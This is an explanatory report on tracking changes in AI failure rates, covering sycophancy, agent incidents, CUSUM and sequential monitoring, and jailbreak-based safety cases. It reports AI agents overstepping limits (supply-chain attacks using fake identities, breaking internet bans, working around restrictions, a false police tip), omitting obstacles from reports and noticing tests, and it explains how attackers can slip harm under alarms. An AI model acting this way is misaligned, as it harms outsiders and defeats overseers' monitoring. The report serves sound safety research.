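In October 2025, OpenAI published three estimates of the reduction in undesired replies in conversations about suicide and self-harm. In real traffic, the estimated fall was 65%. In a test with more than 1,000 difficult conversations, an automated judge found that the share of undesired replies fell from 23% with the previous version of GPT-5 to 9% with the new one, a fall of 61%. In a second test with difficult conversations, clinicians compared the new version with GPT-4o on 630 replies and found 52% fewer undesired ones. Across all the mental health topics they reviewed, the clinicians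 agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

All three results show a large improvement, but they can't be treated as a series because they used different conversations and judges and compared against different earlier models. OpenAI counts a reply as undesired if it doesn't fully follow its guidelines, and the estimates don't show how many people came to harm. OpenAI warned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can greatly change the numbers, and that later figures may not be comparable.

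### An update that made a failure worse

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. It began to withdraw the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of the mistake, says that the update had done well in automated tests and that users who tried it before the full release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy.

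One likely cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like flattery, so these ratings may have weakened the part of the training that had limited sycophancy. User ratings are also a poor way to monitor sycophancy, because they can improve as it gets worse.

OpenAI did not report how much more common sycophancy became, but an average could easily hide a brief increase. For example, if a failure becomes three times as common for four days and then returns to normal, the average for a 30-day month rises by 27% and the average for the year by only 2%. A later comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-5 would not show the increase, because OpenAI had already withdrawn the update.

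### Agents in simulated workplaces

Agents act on a user's behalf, so their failures include harmful actions as well as bad answers. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company calls the model of that name the world's most aligned. Three simulations support the narrower claim that it behaves better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol:

- After a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model oversteps its limits when a task is difficult or impossible. Without its usual safeguards, Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none.
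- In a test of workplace tasks, OpenAI found that Astra caused unintended outcomes 89% less often than Sol. Examples include deleting data and sharing a dashboard too widely.
- In a simulated deployment, a monitor raised 34 flags for serious misbehaviour by Astra in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

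In the third simulation, Astra had 6.3 serious flags per 10,000 tasks, and Sol had 13.5 if it did the same number of tasks. Chance is very unlikely to explain that difference. The improvement was greatest in the test based on a known incident and smallest in the simulated deployment, which covered a wider range of work. OpenAI's training may have worked best on the kind of failure the company had just seen, although the tests also differ in other ways. Socket reports that Astra was flagged more often for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys, so at least one kind of misbehaviour became more common.

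In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. According to the newsletter Transformer, Astra created fake identities and made useful contributions to a project so that its developers would trust it and accept malicious code. In some cases it did so even though the testers had explicitly forbidden it to use the internet.

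Both sets of results can be right, because they concern different tasks. A model may be more careful with office work and still go further when solving a difficult hacking problem. Greater ability could also raise the rate of attacks, if earlier models were equally willing to attack but failed to come up with a plan.

The institute also found that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated. Astra might not attack real developers, in which case the institute's test overstates the danger. But a model may also behave unusually well when it suspects a test, so OpenAI's simulations could understate Astra's failure rate in real use.

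OpenAI released the next versions in November. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that they scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), adds that the new Astra showed more signs of knowing it was in a test.

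The omissions can also distort other measurements. Suppose an agent can't open a necessary file in 100 of every 10,000 tasks, and writes its report without the file each time. If it used to disclose this in 90 of those reports and now discloses it in 70, a log based on the reports would show 20 fewer failures, even though the actual number hadn't changed.

OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. That lowers the failure rate of Codex, but a company that uses the same model in its own software wouldn't benefit unless it added similar instructions.

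### When tests reached real systems

Some failures in 2026 happened outside simulations. In late July, the UK AI Security Institute found that agents it was testing on hacking problems had taken 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which was running without its cyber misuse filters, took the other two.

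In the most serious case, according to the institute's technical paper, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Mythos 5 created an account on the code-sharing site GitHub and contacted the maintainer of an open-source project as part of a supply-chain attack. The agents' attempts failed, and the institute knows of no harm. It is unclear how far the model understood that it was dealing with real people.

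Ten runs out of 122 is 8%, with a 95% range of roughly 5% to 14%. The institute tested several models, so this isn't the failure rate of any one of them. The runs also used hacking problems chosen for their difficulty, so the rate in ordinary use is probably far lower.

Anthropic had similar problems in its own tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. The testers had told the models that the environment was simulated, but a configuration mistake had given the models internet access. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but had not tried to hide what they did.

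In October, Anthropic reported more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip dated from July but took two months to detect and report, so counting incidents by date of discovery would put it in the wrong month. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

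The suspension removes exposure. The expected number of such incidents is:

incidents = runs with live internet access × share of runs in which the model acts on a real system without permission

A model that causes incidents in 8% of its runs with live access will cause about 80 in 1,000 runs, and one that causes them in 1% will cause about 10. Without live access, neither model causes any. A month without incidents after live access was suspended is therefore no evidence that Claude has become more careful.

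By the rule of three, testers would need about 300 runs without an incident to show that the share had fallen below 1%. The model would need to have the same opportunities in those runs as before. Testers could build copies of real websites, or allow access only to sites that they own. Neither method is perfect. For example, a model may behave differently if it detects that a website is a copy.

Suspending access was still a reasonable response, because it protects outsiders while Anthropic works on the cause. But the suspension applies only to Anthropic's internal evaluations, so customers can still connect Claude to the internet. If nothing replaces the live tests, Anthropic may learn less about how a model behaves online before releasing it.

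After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, isolated its training systems more thoroughly, expanded monitoring and strengthened alignment training. Isolation reduces a model's opportunities to cause harm, while alignment training is meant to make the model less likely to take them. A later fall in incidents wouldn't show which of these had worked, and better monitoring could increase the number recorded.

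### Fewer failures per task, more in total

The fairest comparisons have different models answer the same prompts or serve similar users at the same time, as in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5. They show clear improvement on factual errors and sycophancy. Comparisons of agents on the same simulated tasks are also fair, but their results apply to real work only if the models behave the same way there. Waymo's series holds the cities and the definition of a crash constant, though not the traffic, and suggests a modest fall. The incidents during tests can't show a trend, because nobody has published comparable counts of runs with live internet access over time.

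Even when the failure rate falls, the number of failures can rise. Waymo had a third fewer crashes per mile in 2024 than in 2023, but it drove more than four times as far, so its crashes rose from 16 to 47. Total road injuries may still have fallen, since people would otherwise have driven some of those miles. At the June 2026 rates, Waymo could drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile it replaced before total injury crashes increased. Waymo uses some of that margin to drive without passengers, and 31 of its 64 cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied were empty.

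There is no comparable figure for how often people make serious mistakes on the tasks given to agents. If Astra's lower rate of serious flags held in real use, but people gave it three times as many tasks as Sol because it was more reliable, the number of serious failures would rise by 40%.

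## How can a change in a rate be detected as it happens?

OpenAI began to withdraw its sycophantic update of GPT-4o after three days, but many problems take much longer to notice and do damage in the meantime. Anyone who monitors a system has to judge from the data so far whether its misuse or failure rate has changed. Serious failures are rare, so a few weeks of data contain only a handful. Labels also arrive late, because someone often has to read a conversation to find out that it went wrong. Checking the data more often also raises the chance of a false alarm.

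### The cost of checking every week

Suppose a system normally fails four times a week, and its developer wants to know if the rate doubles to eight. The simplest rule is to raise an alarm in any week with eight or more failures. Once the rate has doubled, the alarm comes in just under two weeks on average. But if failures are independent, about 5% of weeks will have eight or more even at the normal rate. That means a false alarm every 20 weeks on average, and a 93% chance of at least one in a year.

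Raising the threshold to 11 reduces false alarms to about one in seven years, but the rule then takes more than five weeks on average to detect the doubling. Every alarm involves a trade between speed and reliability, but a rule that looks at one week at a time makes the trade worse than necessary because it ignores earlier weeks. Three weeks in a row with nine failures each would almost never happen at the normal rate, yet they wouldn't set off the alarm.

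### Cumulative sum charts

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence from successive weeks. For counts, it calculates:

*S* = max(0, previous *S* + count − *k*)

*k* = (bad rate − normal rate) / ln(bad rate / normal rate)

A count equal to the reference value *k* is equally good evidence for either rate. For rates of 4 and 8 a week, *k* is about 5.8. A count above *k* raises the sum and a count below *k* lowers it, but the sum never falls below zero. The developer sets a limit, here 8, and investigates when the sum crosses it.

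| Week | Count | Count − *k* | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | −1.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | +3.2 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 8 | +2.2 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 10 | +4.2 | 9.7 |

The chart raises an alarm in week five, although no single count reached 11. It also gives a rough date for the change. The sum was last at zero in week two, so the higher rate probably began in week three.

*Statistical Process Control* (2026), a set of university lecture slides, explains that a negative sum would mean only that recent data look normal, so the chart resets it to zero. Without this reset, a year at four failures a week would lower the sum by about 92, and after the rate doubled, the sum would need about 41 weeks to return to zero.

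The limit depends on how many false alarms the developer will accept. StatTools' *CUSUM and Shewhart Charts for Poisson Distributed Counts Explained* describes the usual measure, the average run length, which is the expected number of observations between false alarms. For this chart, the average run length is at least (bad rate / normal rate) to the power of the limit. If the bad rate is double the normal rate and the limit is 8, the average run length is at least 2⁸, or 256 weeks. The real average is longer, and software such as Knoth's *pois.cusum.arl* can compute it.

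| Limit | Average weeks between false alarms | Average weeks to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | At least 16 | About 2 |
| 8 | At least 256 | About 4 |
| 12 | At least 4,096 | About 6 |

Raising the limit by one point doubles the guaranteed time between false alarms but delays detection by only about half a week. This helps a developer who watches many rates at once. If a developer runs 50 charts for different failures and products, each with a guarantee of 256 weeks, the guarantee for the whole set is only about five weeks. Raising every limit from 8 to 14 brings the guarantee for the set above 256 weeks and adds less than three weeks' delay.

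A chart tuned to detect a doubling is slow to detect smaller changes. If the rate rises from four to six failures a week, the alarm takes about 15 weeks on average. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows the same pattern for a related method, where the expected delay is shorter when the increase in risk is larger. The chart also has to account for how much the system is used. If use doubles, eight failures a week is normal, so *k* has to double too.

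Researchers have recently applied these charts to language models over much shorter periods. *SafeDream* (2026) adds up risk scores over the turns of a conversation, because an attack spread over several messages may have no single turn that looks dangerous. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies CUSUM to measures of how surprising an agent's behaviour is. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) looks for the point in an answer where a model starts making things up. Its chart raised the alarm after 11 to 13 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 31 for a simpler detector with the same rate of false alarms. These delays cover only the cases the chart caught.

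### Giving recent weeks more weight

An alarm tells the developer that a rate has probably changed, but not what it is now. Suppose a system has 50, 48, 20 and 18 misuses in four weeks with equal exposure. The plain average is 34, a level that fits none of the four weeks. One remedy is to halve the weight of the past each week, so that the latest count has a weight of 1 and the earlier ones have weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8:

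(18 + 20/2 + 48/4 + 50/8) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8) = 46.25 / 1.875 ≈ 25

This is much nearer the new level of about 19. If exposure varies, the analyst divides the weighted misuses by the weighted exposure.

Estimates that adapt faster are also noisier. In a long series, an estimate that halves the weight of past data each week varies by chance as much as a plain average of three weeks. If old data instead keep 90% of their weight each week, the estimate is as steady as an average of 19 weeks, but after a sudden change the old data's share takes about 22 weeks to fall to a tenth. In the example, this slower estimate would still be 32.

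A state-space model chooses the discount from assumptions about how the rate moves. It treats the true level as something hidden that shifts a little each week, and each count as a noisy measurement of it:

level this week = level last week + random shift

count this week = level this week + noise

The estimate then moves part of the way towards each new count:

new estimate = old estimate + gain × (new count − old estimate)

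The gain lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the level moves a lot compared with the noise. In a long series, halving the weight of the past each week corresponds to a gain of 0.5, which is correct when the variance of the weekly shifts is half the variance of the noise. Counts around 34 vary by about six by chance, so for a gain of 0.5 to be correct, the true level would have to shift by about four in a typical week.

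A state-space model also gives a range of uncertainty, which widens when a week's data are missing, and it can include a jump on the date of a new filter. But a model built for shifts of about four will adjust too slowly to a sudden drop from 48 to 20, so it's better to treat such a drop as a change point.

A discounted average can also hide a slow deterioration if the developer uses it as the baseline for an alarm. A failure rate that grows by 2% a week nearly triples in a year, but if the weights halve each week, it never exceeds the baseline by more than about 4%, because the baseline rises too. A fixed baseline avoids this, but *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) cites work suggesting that fixed baselines may be inadequate for agents that learn or face changing inputs. A developer can use a fixed baseline to decide whether the system is still acceptable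 and a moving one to spot sudden changes.

### Dating a change afterwards

Once a series is complete, change-point detection can estimate the date when the rate changed. The simplest version tries every possible date, fits one rate before it and another after it, and picks the date that makes the observed counts most probable. An interrupted time series analysis instead starts from a known date, such as the introduction of a filter.

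For weekly counts of 50, 48, 20 and 18, the best split is after the second week, with rates of 49 and 19 per week. The counts are almost 3,000 times as probable with this split as with the next best one, after the third week. Because the analyst picks the best of many splits, even a series with a constant rate will seem to change somewhere. The best split therefore has to improve the fit over a constant rate by more than it typically would by chance.

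This method uses data from before and after the change, so it usually dates it more accurately than a live alarm does. The date also helps identify the cause. If misuse fell two weeks before a new filter arrived, the filter probably didn't cause the fall, unless attackers knew it was coming.

### Tests that allow any number of looks

A CUSUM chart will eventually raise a false alarm even if the rate never changes. That may be acceptable when an alarm only leads someone to read a few transcripts, but not when it leads a developer to withdraw a model. In the second case, the developer may want to limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

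An ordinary statistical test isn't reliable for detecting a change as it happens, because repeating the test as data come in gives it more chances to be wrong. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) showed this with a simulation in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. When they checked an ordinary bound once, it was wrong 10% of the time, as intended. When they recalculated it as the sample grew to 1,000, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at some point soon rose well above 10%. They also tried dividing the 10% among the checks, which prevents the excess but makes real changes harder to detect.

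A better test keeps a running score of the evidence that the failure rate is too high. Suppose the acceptable rate is 1% and the developer is worried about 2%. The score starts at 1. Each failure multiplies it by 2 (2% divided by 1%), and each success multiplies it by about 0.99 (98% divided by 99%). If the true rate is 1% or less, the score doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The developer can therefore check the score after every task and raise an alarm if it reaches 20. After 1,000 tasks, the score would be about 50 with 20 failures and about 0.04 with ten.

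*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) uses the same multiplication, averaged over many possible bad rates. It proves that the tasks don't have to be independent, as long as the chance of failure at each step never exceeds the acceptable rate. This matters for agents because an agent's early mistakes can affect what it does later.

Podkopaev and Ramdas used a related method to separate harmful changes from benign ones. If a chatbot's users switch from homework to tax questions, its inputs have changed, but nobody needs an alarm if it answers both equally well. Their test works as follows:

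1. Estimate the error rate on data from before release, and calculate an upper bound on it.
2. Choose a tolerance, such as 5 percentage points.
3. As labels arrive, calculate a lower bound on the error rate in use that stays valid however often anyone looks.
4. Raise an alarm if the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

If a model made errors in 10% of 1,000 test cases and the upper bound on its error rate were 12.5%, the lower bound on its error rate in use would have to exceed 17.5% to trigger an alarm. In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted pictures of handwritten digits in several ways. Only moving the digits within the picture consistently harmed the classifier, although this looks like the mildest distortion to a person. An alarm for any change in the inputs would not have shown which distortions harmed the classifier.

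A test that runs from the day of release can be slow to detect a later change. In the betting example, the evidence shrinks while the system works well, and would be close to zero after 10,000 tasks at a failure rate of 1%. If the rate then doubled, the test would typically need almost 9,000 more tasks to raise an alarm, compared with roughly 800 for a test that began on the day of the change.

CUSUM avoids this delay by resetting whenever its evidence falls below the starting value. It is otherwise essentially the same evidence on a logarithmic scale. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe another solution, which is to start a new test at every step and raise an alarm when any test does. This gives up the lifelong guarantee. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, false alarms are only guaranteed to be at least 20 steps apart on average. Matching the chart's 256 weeks would require lowering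 that chance to about 0.4%.

Attackers who know how the alarm works can also exploit it. *Limits of Statistical Assurance* gives an upper limit on how many harmful events above the acceptable number can pass unnoticed. For a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the limit is about 250 over 10,000 tasks and about 2,900 over a million, which is a much smaller share of the tasks. The true limit is lower when harmful events are rare, but a patient attacker can always do some harm without setting off the alarm.

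### When people can label only a few cases

All these methods need to know which tasks failed. People can label only a small share of conversations, and an automated judge makes mistakes. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine the two:

failure rate = judge's rate on unlabelled cases + (people's rate − judge's rate on labelled cases)

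Suppose the judge flags 3% of 10,000 unlabelled conversations as failures. People read another 500 and find ten failures (2%), while the judge flags those ten and four harmless conversations (2.8%). The judge overstates the rate in this sample by 0.8 percentage points, and subtracting that from 3% gives an estimate of 2.2%. The estimate's typical error is about 0.43 percentage points, compared with 0.63 for the 500 human labels alone. Getting the same precision without the judge would take about twice as many human labels.

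The formula for correcting an imperfect detector relies on previously measured error rates, which may be out of date. In this method, people label new cases in every period, so the correction stays current. Zhang and colleagues prove that the limit on false alarms holds however bad the judge is. A poor judge only makes the estimate noisier and the alarm slower. They report more accurate and timely monitoring than with earlier methods in experiments that included a language model judged by another model. The guarantee requires the labelled cases to be a random sample, so a developer can't use only the conversations that users complained about.

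Late labels make the most recent weeks look better than they were. Suppose that only 40% of failures are found within a month. If the developer knows of eight failures from last month, the likely total is 20. On a CUSUM chart of the raw counts, those eight would look like an improvement. The developer can divide recent counts by the share of failures normally found in the time available, or wait for more labels and accept a slower alarm.

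### Designing a monitoring programme

There is little agreed practice for detecting such changes. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on three workshops that NIST held in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. Workshop participants said they lacked trusted standards, performance baselines and thresholds for action. Reliable labels are often late, expensive or missing, and logs are scattered across many machines. The paper lists how often to monitor as an open question.

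The missing baselines can make the alarms less reliable. If the developer in the CUSUM example believes the normal rate is four failures a week when it's really five, false alarms will occur about once every year and a half, far more often than the guaranteed rate.

Running the same test requests on each version of a model gives the cleanest comparison over time. *RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for deploying language models safely, recommends measuring the share of requests for which the new version produces a different type of outcome, such as refusing instead of answering. Some of these differences are noise. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 found that the same version gave a different result 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when asked again. If 9% of outcomes differ after an update, and 7% would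 have differed anyway, the update may have changed little. The developer should therefore measure the noise by running the old version twice before comparing it with the new one. The share of changed outcomes also includes improvements, and it misses answers that have become wrong, because the type of outcome is the same.

Customers need a fixed set too, because a model can change without notice. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes a test of ChatGPT-5 that researchers repeated two months later. The model name was the same, but the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

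Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, built a tool that detects such changes from outside. Every few hours it sends 800 short requests from a fixed set, converts the answers to lists of numbers and measures how far they have moved from a baseline. It adds up the evidence with a test that allows repeated checks, and after an alarm it takes the latest answers as the new baseline. In trials with hourly checks, it needed one check to detect a new model, a new version, different serving software or a compressed copy of the model, and 18 checks to detect a slight reduction in the randomness of the answers.

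The tool detects any change in the answers, whether or not the change does harm. When Leshin and colleagues monitored one open model at several hosting companies, nearly every check of one host raised an alarm, while the developer's own service stayed completely stable. Another host confirmed that an alarm coincided with a hardware switch after a machine failed. An alarm is a good reason to repeat the safety tests, but it isn't evidence that the failure rate has risen.

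A fixed set also becomes less informative as developers learn to pass it. This happened to OpenAI's prompt injection test when two models in a row got perfect scores. *RADE* therefore adds a fresh set for each update. New requests may be harder or easier than the old ones, so the developer should test both the old and new versions of the system on them. If the new version does better on the fixed set but no better on the fresh one, the developer has probably trained it on the test.

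Neither set shows how often problems occur in real use. Measuring that requires a random sample of traffic, which can take a lot of work to read. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, people would have to read 40,000 conversations a week to find the four failures that the CUSUM example assumes. Reading mostly conversations that a detector has flagged takes less work, but reveals little about the failures the detector misses. Suppose the detector flags 10,000 of a million conversations, and people read 2,000 of the rest without finding a failure. By the rule of three, there could still be almost 1,500 failures among the unflagged conversations.

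When the developer replaces the automated judge, the old and new judges should both score the same answers for several weeks. If the old judge finds 200 failures and the new one finds 150, multiplying the old judge's figures by 0.75 makes the two series roughly comparable, but the ratio may differ between types of failure. The chart then needs a new baseline and a new reference value.

A log should record the date of every change to a model, filter, judge or sampling method, and which users it affected. Without one, an analyst who finds a change point can't tell what happened that week. Releasing a new model and a new filter on different days also makes it easier to tell their effects apart.

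The programme also needs a plan for what happens after an alarm. Xie suggests recalibration, an audit, human review, a fallback or suspension of the affected feature. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), which monitors posts from an online forum about ChatGPT, uses retraining when the monitor's overall accuracy falls and has people handle a change in a single feature case by case. One participant in NIST's workshops said it was unclear what the plan was after someone detected an anomaly.

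### A false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. It was doing so in an automated test, which had it invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the page didn't describe a suspect. Anthropic's instructions had prohibited logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but not submitting forms.

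Anthropic discovered Claude's false tip on 28 September, 72 days after the submission, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The police had not known about the submission until then, as Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*. They called the delay "unacceptable".

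The tip itself did little harm, because the police system marked it as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. Without that piece of luck, detectives could have spent up to 81 days on a false lead. A delay also leaves time for the same failure to happen again:

further failures = failures per week × weeks until someone stops them

If a test like this one submitted one false form a week, a 72-day delay would allow about ten more false forms, while a one-day delay would usually allow none. Anthropic ended the testing process after discovering the tip and added a validation step for future tests, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia* (2026).

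A chart can only count failures that someone has found, so a better chart would not have shortened the delay. When the acceptable number of failures is zero, a single one is enough for an alarm, but finding it can be hard. For example, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which models had broken into outside systems and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts with internet access, which in August turned out to contain a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. It found no other cases as severe.

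Checking actions before they happen removes most of the delay. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It might not have stopped the false tip, because Claude was filling in an ordinary form on a page the test had sent it to. A simple rule requiring a person to approve every form before submission would have stopped the tip, but it would also have slowed the test.

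## How should a changing rate enter a risk estimate and a decision to deploy?

A developer with a good alarm still has to decide whether a system is safe enough to release or keep running. An attack success rate isn't enough to decide this, because the same obstacle may stop one attacker and barely delay another. The developer also has to look ahead, since safeguards that are good enough at release may weaken before anyone can repair them.

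*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could use tests of safeguards to decide whether to deploy a system. A safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a particular use of a system is safe enough. In the example, a hypothetical company has an AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm without safeguards. The company argues that safeguards keep the expected harm below a threshold, such as a number of deaths a year.

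### How long does it take to get past the safeguards?

Experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need to ask. A red team, paid to get around the safeguards, then tries to get answers. Each answer gets a score from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the assistant would give without safeguards). This produces a curve for each tester, showing how many requests they had fulfilled after each hour of effort. The developer combines the curves and extends them beyond the length of the test.

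Account bans need a separate test, because testers who keep losing their accounts would spend little time looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer tells testers when they would have been banned, instead of banning them, and adds a penalty to their time. Another team determines the size of the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get a new account despite identity checks.

The attackers in the example are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Clymer and colleagues want the red team to be more skilled than these novices and to earn large sums for succeeding. Testers may search the internet for jailbreaks or buy them on black markets, but they shouldn't own shares in the company, because shareholders would gain from a release. These choices should make the measured evasion time shorter than a novice would need, so the developer would, if anything,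 overestimate the risk.

### From days of effort to expected harm

The developer puts the results into what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model:

risk = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

The average covers the different amounts of time that attackers are willing to invest. In symbols:

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts, *D* is the damage per success, *p*(*t*) is the chance that an attempt succeeds if the attacker spends time *t* on it, and *f*(*t*) describes how common each amount of time is. Safeguards change only *p*(*t*). If evading them takes time *E*, an attacker reaches each level of success later by that amount:

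*p* with safeguards (*t* + *E*) = *p* without safeguards (*t*)

*E* depends on how many requests the attacker has made by then. The uplift is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant at all. (The paper's formula for the risk with no assistant contains the success curve for an unsafeguarded one. This must be a misprint, because the uplift could then never be above zero.)

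Suppose a harmful project takes 20 days with an unsafeguarded assistant, and evading the safeguards takes 40 more. Suppose also that the time people are willing to spend follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 days, so the share who would spend more than *t* days is *e*^(−*t*/30). Of ten attempts, about 5.1 finish without safeguards and 1.4 with them. If the project would take 90 days without AI, about 0.5 would finish anyway. Assuming that everyone who finishes succeeds, the assistant's uplift is 4.6 successes per ten attempts without safeguards and 0.9 with them.

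The UK AI Security Institute's attack time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours. This is a large improvement, but in the same example, adding 7 hours to a project of 20 working days lowers the number who finish only from 5.1 to 5.0. The real effect would probably be larger, because novices are slower than the institute's experts and would have to start again after bans and repairs.

The developer also needs to know how the evasion time will change. Suppose it shrinks by 10% a month as people share better jailbreaks.

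| Months after release | Days to evade safeguards | Finished, of ten attempts | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 29 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 21 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 11 | 3.5 | 3.0 |

If the threshold is an uplift of 1.5, the assistant passes on the day of release and fails a little over three months later. A developer who needs a month for repairs has to start them about two months and a week after release, when the uplift is only 1.3. The decision should therefore depend on the risk forecast for the end of the repair period, as it does in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues.

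### A universal jailbreak after release

The hypothetical developer follows three policies. It tests the assistant before release and doesn't release it if the estimated risk is above the threshold. It keeps the red team working for as long as the assistant is in use. If the developer predicts from the tests that the risk will exceed the threshold, it has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

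Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden failure to check whether a month is soon enough. Novices begin their attempts at random times, and on a chosen date a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards useless. Each novice keeps the progress made so far and continues as quickly as if the assistant had no safeguards. Averaged over many runs, the risk starts to climb when the jailbreak appears, crosses the threshold after three months, and levels off at a higher value. A one-month repair period is therefore short enough. This holds even if nobody can block the jailbreak, because the developer can still restrict access.

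The three months follow from the example's inputs and aren't a finding about real attackers. The delay also depends on when the safeguards slow attackers down. In the case with 20 days of work and 40 of evasion, suppose people spend two days on evasion for every day of useful work. A public jailbreak would let them progress three times as fast, so the rate at which projects finish would triple on the first day. If they have to find one jailbreak before they can start, the rate wouldn't rise until 20 days after the jailbreak became public. The red team's curves can be used to distinguish these cases, because the number of fulfilled requests grows steadily in the first case, while in the second it stays at zero for a long time and then rises sharply.

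The simulation may also contain an error. The paper's pseudo-code counts the progress made before the jailbreak twice. If the actual program did the same, it overstated the risk, and the true delay for these inputs would be longer than three months.

The month for repairs in the safety case starts only when the developer identifies the rising risk, so the developer has about two months to notice it. Anthropic took 72 days to discover Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police. With the same delay here, the repairs would end on day 102, more than a week too late.

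### Testing the repairs

In the example, the developer retrains the assistant and its filters every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. An ordinary red-team test would underestimate how much this helps, because a tester who finds a universal jailbreak can use it on every request in the set before the next retraining. A real novice might need only a few answers a day and would spend the rest of the time on other work.

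Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer repair the test system every 24 hours or after three successful requests, whichever comes first. They assume a novice could benefit from at most three requests in a day. To fulfil a set of 60 requests, a tester then has to get past about 20 successive versions of the safeguards.

If successful jailbreaks are rare, the developer may learn little from the test about how well repairs work. The developer can then edit each jailbreak to make several variants and give each variant to a different tester. One discovery then provides several trials of the repair process, which makes the estimate less dependent on luck. The trials aren't fully independent, though, because the variants all come from the same idea. A repair process that handles them well might still fail against a different kind of attack.

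### Where the estimate could go wrong

The uplift model assumes a fixed number of independent attempts. The independence assumption does not affect the expected number of successes, which is the sum of the individual chances even if the attempts are linked. But a shared jailbreak would make successes more likely to happen close together, and emergency services that can handle one attack may not cope with five.

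A more serious problem is that the simulation assumes the jailbreak doesn't change how many people try or when. If publicity about the jailbreak doubled the attempts from ten to twenty, 10.3 would finish instead of 5.1. Demand for misuse can grow quickly when misuse becomes easy, as it did when Grok's image output rose 14-fold within days. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false but say that a developer can make all of them conservative. To do that here, the developer would have to enter the number of attempts expected after a well-publicised jailbreak, and nobody knows that number.

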